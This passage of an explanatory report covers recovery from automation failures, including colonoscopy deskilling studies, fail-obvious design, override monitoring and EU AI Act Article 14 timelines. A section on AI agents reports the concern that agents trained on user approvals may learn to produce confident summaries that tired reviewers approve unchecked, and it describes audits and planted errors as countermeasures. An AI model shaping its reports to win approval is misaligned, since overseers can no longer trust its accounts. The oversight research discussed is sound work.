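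The aids disappeared between blocks of work, so no student had to notice the loss in the middle of a task. Noticing a wrong diagnosis was much harder. Near the end of the two hours, each aid misdiagnosed one fault, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had the skill to find the fault and had opened every reading they needed, but they did not notice that the aid was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

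### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Skills that doctors have built over decades may be more durable. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

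Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, and the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas.

But this study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*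 (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

One of the study's results supports these doubts. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. AI usually increases detection, so there may have been fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it has already damaged. The decline was also uneven. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the five women among the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of it.

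A Norwegian trial has since produced a more reassuring result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which the trial used as a stand-in for adenomas.

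| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a small lasting decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they gained about a year and a half of experience between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and because three of them performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last period.

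Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore be real but temporary. That would make it less of a concern for training than for takeovers, since a doctor whose AI breaks down during a working day is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

### Backups, raw data and obvious failures

An independent backup instrument can supply evidence after the main system has failed. A ward might keep a printed dosing table and a scale that works without the network. Bainbridge reported a suggestion that plants should wire their most important displays directly to the instruments and use computer screens for the details. Otherwise, in an emergency, operators may lose the displays they are used to.

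The evidence for backups comes mostly from individual cases. The Loran-C receiver on the Royal Majesty worked throughout the voyage, and the position it showed would have revealed the error. The ship ran aground anyway, so having a backup is not enough. Somebody also has to pay for it, maintain it and practise with it. An outdated printed table could be more dangerous than no table.

A cheaper precaution is to keep the raw data available when the software that makes recommendations stops. If a tablet gets the patient's weight directly from her record, the weight stays on screen when the dose calculator crashes, whereas a recommendation-only display would show nothing. The Berlin students could still open the tank levels and flow rates after losing their aids, which presumably helps explain why they diagnosed faults as well as before. But no group lost the readings too, so the experiment didn't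 measure how much they helped. The hospital would have to build and test a second data connection, and the tablet would still show the wrong weight if the record was wrong.

Systems also need clear degraded modes, meaning reduced ways of working after a fault. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. The Royal Majesty's receiver kept supplying smooth, plausible positions after it had lost the satellite signal, and a small mode label did not alert anyone. A dose calculator without a valid weight could show "0.1 mg per kg, weight needed" instead of a dose, so nobody could mistake a guess for a recommendation.

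Withholding doses interrupts nurses' work. If the calculator withholds 2% of 10,000 doses and each takes five minutes to sort out, nurses lose almost 17 hours. If the interruptions are too frequent, nurses may start entering any believable weight to get a dose, which would defeat the purpose of withholding it.

### Practice without the aid

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but learning to react fast requires a realistic and presumably expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Exposing people to failures of the aid, as the Berlin group did, trains them to notice when it fails. Manual practice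 is meant to help them with what they have to do next.

There is little direct evidence that such practice preserves skill, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. Its doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after they began using it. If AI caused the decline, this unaided work did not prevent it. Perhaps the doctors needed feedback on what they had missed, which routine work seldom provides.

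Practising without the system on real patients also denies them its help. At the rates in the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors doing 100 practice colonoscopies would find polyps in about eight fewer patients than they would with the system. Nurses can practise dose calculations on invented patients, which takes only their time.

### Finding everyone affected

After the nurse corrects the weight, the wrong figure may still be affecting her patient's care. Suppose a log shows that the calculator used it for three drugs. A colleague has already given the first, the second is in the pump and the third is due at noon. Staff can watch for side effects from the first, adjust the second and cancel the third. Without a log, they would have to remember or reconstruct all this. The case for logs rests on such reasoning rather than on experiments that timed recoveries. Logs need storage, privacy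 protection and someone to read them. They also have to record what the user saw, because software that has since changed may produce a different dose from the same inputs.

Monitoring across many users can reveal a failure that no individual recognises. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, most participants did not notice the AI's decline, yet together they overruled 280 of its last 480 labels (58%). In the first block, their accuracy implies that they overruled at most 29%. Anyone who saw the pooled figures would have had good reason to investigate, even without knowing the correct diagnoses.

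A hospital would need a team to watch these figures and the authority to switch the system off. A change in patients or staff could also alter the override rate, so some investigations would find nothing wrong. If users copy the AI's errors, the override rate may hardly change. To catch those errors, the team needs to check a sample of decisions against what later happened to the patients.

### Monitoring the overseers

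Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Users often have to approve one step after another, and they stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising such systems weakens the skills that supervision requires. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired users approve without checking carefully.

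They want developers to build in support for attention and judgment, and employers to protect both over time. Several of their proposals concern recovery:

- Users regularly do the underlying task without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work.
- Software tracks whether people are approving faster, overriding less or asking for less evidence as the stakes rise.
- Employers plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output. A user who misses them gets a break, a different task or more training.
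- Auditors review past decisions and compare an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions.

Breaks, rotation, canaries and audits work even when a tired person does not realise that her judgment has slipped. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Tracking is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, a nurse whose manager times her reviews can leave the screen open without reading it.

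Bainbridge had warned against something like canaries because she thought that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it. Suppose one real dose in 1,000 is wrong and a hospital plants an error in one of every 200. Five of every six errors will be tests, so a nurse who finds an error may assume it is not urgent. Planted errors might still be worthwhile if they are rare and the software reveals each one immediately, before it can reach a patient. Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but do not test them.

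They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives the user results to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. The workload does differ, but that doesn't show that using agents causes lasting damage. Their evidence comes partly from users' own reports of flagging attention, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss among doctors.

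### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these abilities for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
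- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must also confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

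These duties cover many of the steps from noticing a failure to acting on it, but Article 14 sets no time limit for recovery and does not mention backup instruments or unaided practice. Making users aware of automation bias may also achieve little. Skitka's students missed just as many unannounced events after learning about such errors. A stop button makes a dose calculator safe only if the nurse can then work out the dose another way. A calculator that only multiplies a weight by a fixed rate probably falls outside the Act, which does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

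Article 14 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and critical infrastructure. High-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives 2 August 2028 as the date for the full roll-out.

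When the amendment passed, the Commission still had to issue guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the Commission must also explain how makers of products under other EU laws can comply without unnecessary work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) covers human oversight in general in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written a guideline specifically on Article 14, but it is national guidance and refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024.
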